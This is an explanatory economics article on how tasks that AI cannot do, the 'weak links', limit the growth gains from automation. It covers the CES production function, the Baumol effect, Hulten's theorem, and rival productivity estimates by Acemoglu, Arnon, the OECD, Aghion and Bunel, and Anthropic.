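# How the tasks AI cannot do limit the economic effect of automating the rest

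## Why the tasks left to people can hold back the whole economy

In partial automation, machines do some of the tasks needed to produce something and people do the rest. A task is a unit of work that either a person or a machine could do, such as reviewing a contract. Industrial economies have normally worked this way for two centuries, with looms, engines and computers taking over some of the tasks. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends partial automation to work such as writing code, reading medical scans and drafting legal documents.

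Knowing what share of tasks AI can do is not enough to predict how much more the economy will produce, or when. If software takes over nine tenths of the work on a product, output might rise tenfold, or it might not rise at all because nobody can speed up the last tenth. Some economists expect the remaining tasks to keep growth near its historical rate for at least a decade or two. Many people at AI companies expect machines to take over those tasks too, within years.

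### Two tasks in a law firm

Suppose every contract at a law firm needs one hour of drafting and one hour of review, and the firm's lawyers supply 100 hours of each per week. The firm completes 100 contracts a week. Software then multiplies the supply of drafting by ten. If each contract still needs its full hour of review, the firm still completes 100 contracts a week, and unreviewed drafts pile up. Review is now a bottleneck task, meaning that its limited supply holds down total output no matter how much drafting the firm can do.

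Real tasks are seldom so rigid. Several hours' worth of machine drafting may produce a contract clean enough for a lawyer to review in half an hour, so the extra drafting replaces some of the review. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily a firm can replace one task with another. If drafting becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to review, a firm minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of drafting to review by σ percent. When σ is 0, the firm cannot change this ratio. The tasks are complements when σ is below 1, meaning that each is essential, and substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning that plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

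The CES production function (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution") turns this into arithmetic:

Y = (a·D^ρ + b·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the number of contracts, D the hours of drafting, R the hours of review, and a and b are weights that add up to 1. If both weights are ½ and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/D + ½/R). As drafting hours grow, ½/D shrinks towards zero and only the review term remains. With 100 hours of review, output approaches but never reaches 200 contracts. The table shows weekly output for four values of σ while review stays at 100 hours.

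| σ | Drafting × 2 | Drafting × 10 | Drafting × 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 182 | just under 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 141 | 316 | about 3,160 | none |
| 2 | 146 | 433 | about 26,600 | none |

If drafting only doubles, the value of σ hardly matters once it is above zero, but it matters enormously when one task becomes a thousand times more abundant, which is the case people have in mind when they talk about AI. The firm could also retrain its drafters as reviewers, which would give it 200 hours of review and double the two limits to 200 and 400 contracts, but would not remove them.

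Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same formula to the whole US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, with σ below 1. In the simplest version, without weights, if every task but one is done in infinite quantity, output equals the quantity of the remaining task. Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links", an idea also found in the O-ring theory of production. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within any single task. A machine can therefore completely replace a person at drafting, but no amount of drafting can replace review.

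### The Baumol effect

A low σ also affects prices and jobs, and economists worked out how long before AI. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work grows at a steady rate in one sector and stays constant in the other, because there the labour is itself what the customer pays for. His extreme example was a horn quintet. Half an hour of music takes five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and few listeners would welcome an attempt to reduce that.

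Wages in the two sectors rise together because workers can move between them. If wages and productivity in manufacturing both rise by 2 percent a year, the cost of a manufactured good does not change. The quintet has to match the wage rise with no gain in productivity, so its cost keeps rising by 2 percent a year. If buyers can do without the activity, it shrinks into a luxury trade, as hand-worked furniture did. If they keep buying it, as with education, the slow sector employs a growing share of the workforce.

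Baumol then considered a society that keeps the two outputs in fixed proportion, which amounts to σ = 0. Growth of total output falls over time, following r/(1 + K·e^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time in years and K is the starting ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. If r stays at 2 percent and the workforce starts evenly split, the economy initially grows at 1 percent a year. After 50 years, the slow sector employs 73 percent of workers and growth is about 0.5 percent. After 100 years, it employs 88 percent and growth is 0.24 percent.

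This is the Baumol effect, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending and drag on overall growth. Conversely, farming's share of output and employment has fallen towards zero in rich countries as its productivity soared. Computing is another example. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, noted that the share of US GDP paid to computers rose to about 3 percent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 percent. The number of computers grew enormously over those years, but their price fell even faster, as happens when σ is below 1.

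Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to automation in their 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, until people do almost none. Labour still earns around two thirds of national income, because the few tasks people still do are indispensable and expensive. In their account, growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

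Baumol thought that which sector an activity belonged to depended on its technology and hardly at all on accidents of its history. But he left open the possibility that an activity could leave the slow sector. He wrote that "without a complete revolution in our approach to teaching", class sizes would stay within limits, and he granted that the mass media had already created close substitutes for live performance. Jones and his critics disagree about how many activities will leave the slow sector because of AI, and how soon.

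### A hundred million times more transistors

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In slides of May 2026 under the same title, Jones illustrates this with a chain of 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong may change little, because the other three still break.

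The published essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), compares this with a longer record. Average US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and several of them automated part of the work of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps each new technology kept growth from slowing as the gains from the previous one ran out. In that case AI could do the same, and growth could continue at 2 percent for some decades more.

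Jones still calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. He thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, and he expects AI to change far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His claim is about the timing of these effects, and the transistor comparison supports it only in part. The comparison shows that a vast supply of one input does little while people still do the related tasks. But people were still choosing the hypotheses, so the comparison cannot show what happens once a machine chooses them.

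### When machines do nearly everything

The opposing view uses the same formula. In the law firm example with σ = 0.5, ten times as much drafting raised output from 100 contracts to 182. If software also supplies ten times as much review, output rises to 1,000, so most of the gain comes when review is automated too. A low σ therefore implies a long wait followed by a steep rise, and anyone who expects a short wait has little reason to care how low σ is.

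Jones set out a route to that point in his 2025 talk, and said it was not clear to him where it had to break down. AI agents automate most coding, then design better algorithms and chips, making it possible to run billions of virtual research assistants. These take over most of what a person can do at a computer, including designing robots, and the robots take over physical work. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, report that the leading laboratories have converged on the prediction that AI may match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains within a decade. Growth forecasts depend heavily on how soon automation comes. In the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, because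 it predicts earlier automation.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, looks for the source of the gap in Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks. Coey argues that in practice firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This seems right, and Baumol's analysis strengthens the point, because the scarcer a human task becomes, the more it costs and the more anyone stands to earn by automating it. Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, a kind of labour that firms could expand by investing, and to separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could speed up its own improvement. Adding digital workers would change less than it seems, because a digital worker that fully replaces a person at some task is, in Jones and Tonetti's terms, a machine that has become good at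 that task. The dispute is again about how soon such machines arrive. The failure to separate ideas about AI from other ideas is a real omission. Coey concedes that such extensions are vastly easier to suggest than to build.

However, a high reward does not guarantee a quick solution. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. AI will also not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out, so their scarcity would still limit an economy with no human bottlenecks left.

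### What counts as transformative AI

Many AI forecasts try to predict when "transformative AI" will arrive. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the term with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which refer to what a system can do rather than to its effects.

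The comparison is vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change on that scale would look like. Under a narrower economic definition, AI is transformative when it changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters use a stricter test, explosive growth, often defined as 30 percent a year or more. Output doubles in less than three years at that rate, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

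Under either test, predicting when AI will gain the capability is not enough to predict when it will be transformative. Suppose two forecasters agree that by some year machines will do, at almost no cost, the tasks that make up 95 percent of production costs today, while the supply of the other 5 percent stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, output can rise to 20 times its starting level under the CES formula, which would clearly be transformative. If σ is 0.2, output can only about double. So forecasters who agree about AI's capabilities but assume different values of σ may disagree about whether the transformation will come then or only after the last 5 percent is automated.

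Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, an AI that excels only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system even if the rest of the economy had changed little.

An estimate of the economic effect has to go through these steps:

1. Weigh the tasks that AI takes over by their share of total costs, since a long list of tasks may account for little spending.
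2. Find the limit that the remaining tasks would set if the automated ones became almost free.
3. Choose a value for σ, which decides how tightly that limit binds.
4. Correct the result for the way firms organise work, and for laws that require a person to do or approve something.
5. Judge whether AI will master the remaining tasks at about the same time or one by one over decades.
6. Project growth year by year, counting research among the tasks that AI may automate.

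## A first estimate from cost shares

The simplest way to estimate the economic effect of AI is to multiply the automated tasks' share of total costs by the percentage saved on those tasks. If AI cuts costs by 20 percent on tasks that account for 5 percent of the total, the economy can produce the same output for 1 percent less. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, then rises by about 1 percent.

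### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the general rule, now called Hulten's theorem, in 1978. A small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the gain times that activity's share of the economy.

Suppose a contract costs a law firm $100, of which drafting is $20, and software makes drafting 5 percent cheaper. If the firm changes nothing else, the contract costs $99. The firm might also rearrange its work, using more drafting and less review. But it had already chosen the cheapest mix at the old prices, so a small shift in either direction saves almost nothing. The same reasoning in symbols, with pᵢ as the price of task i, xᵢ as the amount of it used per contract and C as the lowest possible cost of a contract:

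C = Σ pᵢxᵢ, so dC = Σ xᵢ dpᵢ + Σ pᵢ dxᵢ

The last sum is zero for small changes, because a firm at its lowest cost cannot save anything by slightly changing the mix while still producing the contract. Dividing the rest by C gives

dC/C = Σ sᵢ (dpᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ = pᵢxᵢ/C is the task's cost share. A 5 percent fall in the price of a task with a 20 percent share therefore lowers the total by 1 percent.

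The elasticity of substitution σ does not appear in this result because it barely affects the saving when the change is small. In the example, the exact saving is 1.00 percent if σ is 0 and 1.04 percent if σ is 2. If drafting became 90 percent cheaper, the savings would be 18 and 64 percent, so the theorem fails for large gains. The theorem also assumes competitive markets, in which prices reflect costs.

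When firms buy from one another, the right weight for an industry is its sales divided by GDP, and these weights add up to more than 1. Cheaper accounting, for instance, also lowers the costs of every carmaker that buys it.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to put a ceiling on what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. Most later estimates of this kind borrow the method. It comes down to three numbers:

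0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would be at most 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

The 20 percent is the share of US labour tasks exposed to AI. A task is exposed if AI is estimated to be able to perform it or speed it up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Acemoglu took the figure from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs*, which rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. The ratings reflect what language models could do in 2023.

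Only some exposed tasks are worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that, at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from using AI in 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general and kept it fixed for the decade.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the gains in two studies from 2023, 40 percent for professional writing with ChatGPT and 14 percent for customer service with an AI assistant. The average is a saving of 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, and he assumed no saving on the rest, so the total cost of those tasks falls by 14.4 percent.

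The first draft, from April 2024, had a slightly higher result. A Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), quoted it as 0.71 percent and cautioned that this was the gain for the whole decade, though it added that 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) gives the labour share used in that draft as 57 percent, which is enough to explain the difference.

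Acemoglu then cut the ceiling from 0.66 to 0.53 percent because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. A doctor choosing between treatments for a patient with several illnesses, for example, may never find out whether another choice would have worked better. This is equivalent to lowering the average cost saving from 14.4 to 11.5 percent.

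Later evidence gives this adjustment little support. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from November 2025. Claude succeeded at 70 percent of tasks that need less than a high-school education and at 66 percent of college-level ones. It saved more time on the more complex tasks, enough to outweigh the extra failures. But years of schooling are only a rough measure of how hard a task is for a machine to learn, and Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded. That judgement is least reliable for tasks with no clear measure of success.

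### Exposure measures and their faults

The exposed share depends heavily on how researchers read the ratings, even though it looks like the most solid number in the calculation. Eloundou and colleagues placed each task in one of five categories by how much of it AI could do well: none, under 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. They also scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to make comparisons easier.

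Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, traced Acemoglu's 20 percent to a misreading of these scores. Acemoglu treated them as percentages of work. Tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent had a score of 0.5, which he read as exactly half. He required more than half, so he excluded the whole category. He counted tasks in the 90-to-99-percent category at only 75 percent. Arnon used the midpoint of each range instead and found that the exposed share of labour income was 40 percent. Using the original scores directly as weights gives 38 percent. Adding the tasks of which AI could do less than half raises Arnon's figure to 48 percent.

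Correcting this reading doubles Acemoglu's result to about 1.3 percent, without any new assumption about what AI can do. The correction is convincing because it follows the definitions the raters used.

Other measures differ more widely. Aghion and Bunel cite one task-based study that finds 18.5 percent of tasks exposed in advanced countries. Another, based on the abilities that jobs require, finds about 60 percent in the United States and 68 percent in the United Kingdom. The higher figures are shares of tasks, not GDP. Aghion and Bunel treat the two as similar because they assume that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. But Arnon estimates that AI could do 75.5 percent of the tasks in office and administrative support, 47.5 percent in legal occupations and 8.9 percent in construction.

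A list of tasks also doesn't show how much time workers spend on each one. Appel and colleagues found Claude conversations covering only two of the nine tasks listed for data entry workers, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the job. Claude covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time. Appel and colleagues therefore weight each task by the hours spent on it and by Claude's success rate. Even this measure can mislead, because a conversation that matches a teacher's task of giving lectures may not reduce the time the teacher spends lecturing.

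### The rival estimates

The table lists the main estimates by factor. Depending on the estimate, "put to use" means either the share of exposed tasks that firms can automate at a profit or the share of firms that adopt AI.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Put to use | Saving on those tasks | Result for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | TFP up 0.66% in ten years (0.07 points a year) |
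| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | TFP up 1.5% by 2035 (about 0.15 points a year) |
| OECD | 50–80% in knowledge-intensive services, 10–30% in manual sectors | 23% or 40% | 30% of labour and capital cost | TFP up 0.25–0.6 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | TFP up 6.8% in ten years (0.68 points a year) |
| Anthropic | 18–20%, from observed use | all | about 90% of labour time, before failures | labour productivity up 1.8 points a year, or 1.0–1.2 after failures |

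Arnon's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's mainly because his exposed share is larger. It would be higher still if he didn't assume gradual adoption. He expects AI to spread about as computers and the internet did, reaching 40 to 50 percent of workers in its first decade or so. The boost to annual TFP growth therefore peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, and TFP is 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

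Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposed share is 3 times as large as his, their profitable share 2.2 times and their labour saving 1.5 times. Their weakest input is the 60 percent exposure, for the reason given above. They have a much stronger case against Acemoglu's profitable share of 23 percent. Keeping that share fixed implies that AI gets no cheaper for ten years, but the cost of computing had been falling by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, about half of the exposed vision tasks would become profitable to automate within a decade. If costs halved every year, about 80 percent would. The 23 percent also comes from computer vision, which is a narrow field from which to judge AI as a whole.

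Aghion and Bunel reached their 40 percent labour saving by including a study in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. For customer service workers, they used the 25 percent gain after a few months with the assistant rather than the 14 percent gain in the first month. As a check, they compared AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth would rise by 1.3 points a year if AI repeated Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it repeated the US computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

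In *Miracle or Myth*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) add up the gains in each sector, include the benefit to firms that buy from it, and subtract a Baumol effect for sectors that AI helps little. Their low scenario uses the same 23 percent as Acemoglu, but as the share of firms that adopt AI (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025, slides). Their result is still several times higher than his, partly because they apply the 30 percent gain to capital as well as labour, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the desk and the computer. That alone doubles Acemoglu's 14.4 percent. The assumption is reasonable for office work if firms then give up the space or fill it.

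In a later paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. They expect slower adoption in Italy and Japan, and the mix of industries also matters. The five sectors most exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the US economy but only around 15 percent in Japan, Italy and Germany.

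Anthropic's estimate starts from what people already do with Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) compares the inputs to this estimate with Acemoglu's and finds that both cover just under a fifth of the wage bill. The estimates differ because of the other two factors, profitability and speedup. Anthropic doesn't test for profitability because it reasons that people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worth it. It also uses speedups of 9 to 12 times, while the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure found 1.2 to 1.6 times. A tenfold speedup saves 90 percent of the time a task takes. Applied to a fifth of all work and spread over ten years, that saving comes to roughly 1.8 points a year.

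In January 2026 Appel and colleagues adjusted this estimate for failed tasks by multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate. The estimate fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations in the Claude app, and to 1.0 for the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. With σ at 0.5 between the tasks within each occupation, the figures were 0.8 and 0.6. The adjustment is still generous, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when it may have wasted some, and ignores the time spent checking answers that turn out to be right. Users also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage, which probably raises the measured success rate.

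Labour productivity figures are higher than TFP figures for the same technology because firms respond to higher productivity by investing in more equipment per worker. The OECD's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP, for instance, corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. Converted at a similar ratio, Anthropic's corrected estimate is 0.6 to 0.8 points of TFP a year, close to Aghion and Bunel's.

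Few of these gaps reflect different views about how fast AI will improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, found the same pattern in the longer run. It attributes most of the experts' disagreement to different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different views about when such AI will arrive.

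### The calculation with newer inputs

Acemoglu's formula can easily be rerun with the newest measured time savings, from Anthropic's January 2026 report. A 90 percent saving, reduced by a third for failures as in the Claude app, becomes a 60 percent saving in labour time. Separate experiments suggest that a saving of this size is plausible. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested consultants, data analysts and managers, and found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Ten more years at that rate would cut it by 57 percent, on top of what existing models already save.

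The table below changes one input at a time and keeps labour at 53 percent of costs throughout, the share implied by Acemoglu's figures.

| Change | Exposed | Put to use | Labour saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Time savings from 2026 report | 20% | 23% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Exposure as Arnon reads it | 40% | 23% | 60% | 3% |
| Half of exposed tasks worth automating | 40% | 50% | 60% | 6.4% |
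| All exposed tasks automated | 40% | 100% | 60% | 13% |

The most defensible results are 3 and 6.4 percent, or about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year. That is five to ten times Acemoglu's figure and similar to the OECD's range. The result in the bottom row would require every firm to automate everything it could within ten years, and no earlier technology has been adopted nearly that fast.

Two of the inputs are probably too low. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and the time savings come from models that Anthropic had already replaced by the end of 2025. On the other hand, the 60 percent saving comes from tasks that people chose to give to Claude, and the calculation applies it to many tasks that nobody has tried. The theorem also holds only for small changes, so it is less reliable for a saving this large.

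### New products, research and deeper automation

The calculation covers savings on tasks that people do today. Acemoglu discusses three other ways AI could raise output but leaves them out of the estimate.

AI could improve work that machines already do, such as checking factory goods or managing stock. Economists call this a deepening of automation. Acemoglu leaves it out because generative AI affects quite different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is true of chatbots, but the same kind of neural network now also helps to control robots, steer cars and detect card fraud. The omission could matter a good deal. If machines and software account for 40 percent of costs, a 1 percent gain in their productivity would add 0.4 percent to TFP, more than half of Acemoglu's total. Electricity, machine tools and cheap steel set a large precedent, since they mostly improved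 production that was already mechanised.

The value of new products and new kinds of work is harder to estimate. Acemoglu accepts that they could be worth more than savings on existing tasks, but points out that some would be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Drawing on research into social media, Acemoglu calculates that such activities might raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. This is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of well-being, but it doesn't justify leaving new products out of a forecast of output, since a 2 percent rise in GDP would be three times the gain from everything the estimate includes.

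AI could also speed up research, and so raise productivity growth. Acemoglu considers large advances of this kind unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, and say their figure may be a lower bound for that reason. They note, however, that millions of candidate materials proposed by AI still have to pass laboratory tests.

Some omissions make the estimates too high. Arnon does not account for lower quality when AI does the work. Aghion and Bunel warn that the few companies that control data and computing power could keep out new competitors and slow growth, as they believe happened after the computer boom.

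## The limit on output when some tasks become almost free

Hulten's theorem fails for large gains because it uses only a task's starting share of total costs, and that share changes as the task becomes more productive.

### Why the cost share shrinks

Suppose again that a contract costs a law firm $100, of which $20 is drafting, and that σ is 0.5. Software doubles the amount of drafting the firm gets from the same lawyers, and nobody changes jobs. Because drafting is now more plentiful, its price relative to review falls to a quarter of what it was. Its cost share drops from 20 to 11 percent, so the next 1 percent gain in drafting raises output by only 0.11 percent.

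The theorem therefore still works for each small step, provided one updates the share every time. Let g be the natural logarithm of the productivity gain, which is 0.69 for a doubling and 2.3 for a tenfold gain. If the inputs to each task stay fixed, the CES formula implies that the share s changes at the rate s(1 − s)(1 − 1/σ) as g rises. Adding up the steps gives an approximation for moderate gains:

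ln(Y₁/Y₀) ≈ s·g + ½·s(1 − s)(1 − 1/σ)·g²

Y₀ and Y₁ are output before and after. The first term comes from Hulten's theorem. The second is a correction, which is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the general version for an economy of many connected industries.

The table applies the approximation to the law firm, with σ at 0.5, and compares it with the exact result.

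| Drafting | Hulten's theorem | With the correction | Exact CES result |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | +8.4% | +7.0% | +7.1% |
| × 2 | +15% | +10.5% | +11% |
| × 10 | +58% | +3.7% | +22% |
| × 100 | +151% | −54% | +24.7% |

The correction works well for gains of up to about two times. Above 3.5 times, it wrongly implies that more drafting reduces output, so only the exact formula is safe for large gains.

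Forecasts based on measured time savings need only a modest adjustment. The larger of the two most defensible estimates in the previous section was a 6.4 percent gain over ten years, from a 32 percent fall in the cost of tasks that make up a fifth of the total. With inputs fixed, the exact formula gives a gain of 5.6 percent if σ is 0.3 and 4.4 percent if σ is 0.2.

### The limit

Written in terms of cost shares, the CES formula is

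Y₁/Y₀ = [(1 − s) + s·x^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and x is the factor by which the automated tasks become more productive. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows. Only the term for the remaining tasks is left, and output approaches

Y₁/Y₀ = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this limit to find what would happen if AI did some set of tasks with infinite productivity. It depends on only two numbers, the tasks' share of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. In a competitive market, spending on a task already reflects how much of it there is and how much it matters, so neither has to be estimated separately. When the cost share is small, output rises by roughly σ/(1 − σ) times that share. If σ is 0.5, making a task free therefore adds about as much to output as the task used to cost.

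The table gives the limit as a multiple of starting output for three cases that Jones and Tonetti consider.

| Tasks that become free | Cost share | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 1/3 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Producing unlimited software would raise US output by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. The 2 percent share is on the low side because it comes from the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Even with a share of 5 percent, output would rise by at most 2.2 percent.

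Jones and Tonetti assume that half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour pays for cognitive work, defined as work a person could do remotely at a computer. Making all of that work free would raise output by 19 percent if σ is 0.3 (their paper gives 18). This assumes an infinite productivity gain, but when σ is this low, a tenfold gain already delivers 99 percent of the increase. At σ = 0.75, a tenfold gain delivers only a third of the increase that would come from making the work free.

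The bottom row is the most sensitive to σ and to how one measures the 95 percent. Jones and Tonetti describe it as 95 percent of tasks, but the formula requires a share of costs, and the two can differ widely. By their count, people did 19 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023 and earned 58 percent of the income, with machines accounting for the rest of both. If the last 5 percent of tasks accounted for 20 percent of costs, the limit at σ = 0.3 would be 2 times starting output instead of 3.6.

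The column for a σ of 0.2 is the best guide to Jones and Tonetti's current view. The March 2026 version of their paper uses 0.3, based mainly on estimates of how easily machines replace workers. By July, according to Bayesian Investor, they were using 0.2. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the newest version, Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November. It probably uses 0.2 too, because the figures Neely (2026) quotes from it in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* fit 0.2 but not 0.3. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the gain for cognitive work from 19 to 11 percent.

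Jones and Tonetti also use history to illustrate the limit. In the March version of their paper, they suppose that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. US private business would then have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, because the improvements would have been confined to tasks that mattered less and less. In their January draft, the estimated loss was essentially all of that growth.

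This result is weaker evidence for the limit than it appears. The calculation assumes a low σ from the start, and the loss ranges from 57 percent at σ = 0.1 to more than 100 percent at σ = 0.5. It also depends on how fast machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT to label lists of tasks decade by decade. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast, their minimum advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points of productivity growth a year to 0.1, which leaves almost no gain to lose.

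### When the freed workers move

This limit assumes that the supply of the remaining tasks stays fixed. That is a strange assumption for cognitive work, since automating all of it would leave a large part of the workforce with nothing to do. Some of these people would move to the work that machines cannot do, and output would rise further.

The simplest way to include them is to imagine an economy that uses only labour. If every worker earns the same wage, tasks with a cost share of s employ a fraction s of the workforce. Once machines do those tasks for nothing, everyone can work on the rest. Labour there rises from 1 − s of the workforce to all of it, or by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output of every remaining task rises by the same factor, and so does the limit:

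(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the limit rises from 1.19 to 1.78. The same exponent appears in Jones and Tonetti's analysis of past automation, where concentrating labour on fewer tasks raises its productivity.

The difference is far greater when nearly everything is automated. If the automated tasks account for 95 percent of costs, moving the freed workers multiplies the limit by 20. At σ = 0.2, output could then rise to 42 times its starting level, compared with about twice that level if nobody moved. Using the limit to argue that 95 percent automation would not transform the economy therefore means assuming that the freed workers stay idle, and the argument depends on this at least as much as on a low σ.

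The labour-only version assumes that a software developer who earned $60 an hour would be worth $60 an hour rewiring old buildings or looking after dementia patients at night. It also leaves out machines, buildings and land. In Jones and Tonetti's example, a third of GDP goes to cognitive work, a third to other work and a third to capital. If all the cognitive workers move, the labour available for other work doubles, but the workers would have to share the existing vans, tools and hospital beds. The next table shows this case for the same values of σ, with labour and capital doing separate tasks.

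| Limit when cognitive work becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Workers move, capital stays fixed | 1.30 | 1.48 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Labour-only economy | 1.66 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Workers move and capital doubles | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

Output could eventually exceed the labour-only figure, and more than double even at σ = 0.2, once investment supplies the extra equipment. The top row is the better guide to the first year or two, and the lower rows describe an economy that has had time to retrain people and build equipment.

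Retraining could be slow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its mildest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. So the faster automation comes, the further the economy is likely to be from the lower rows of the table.

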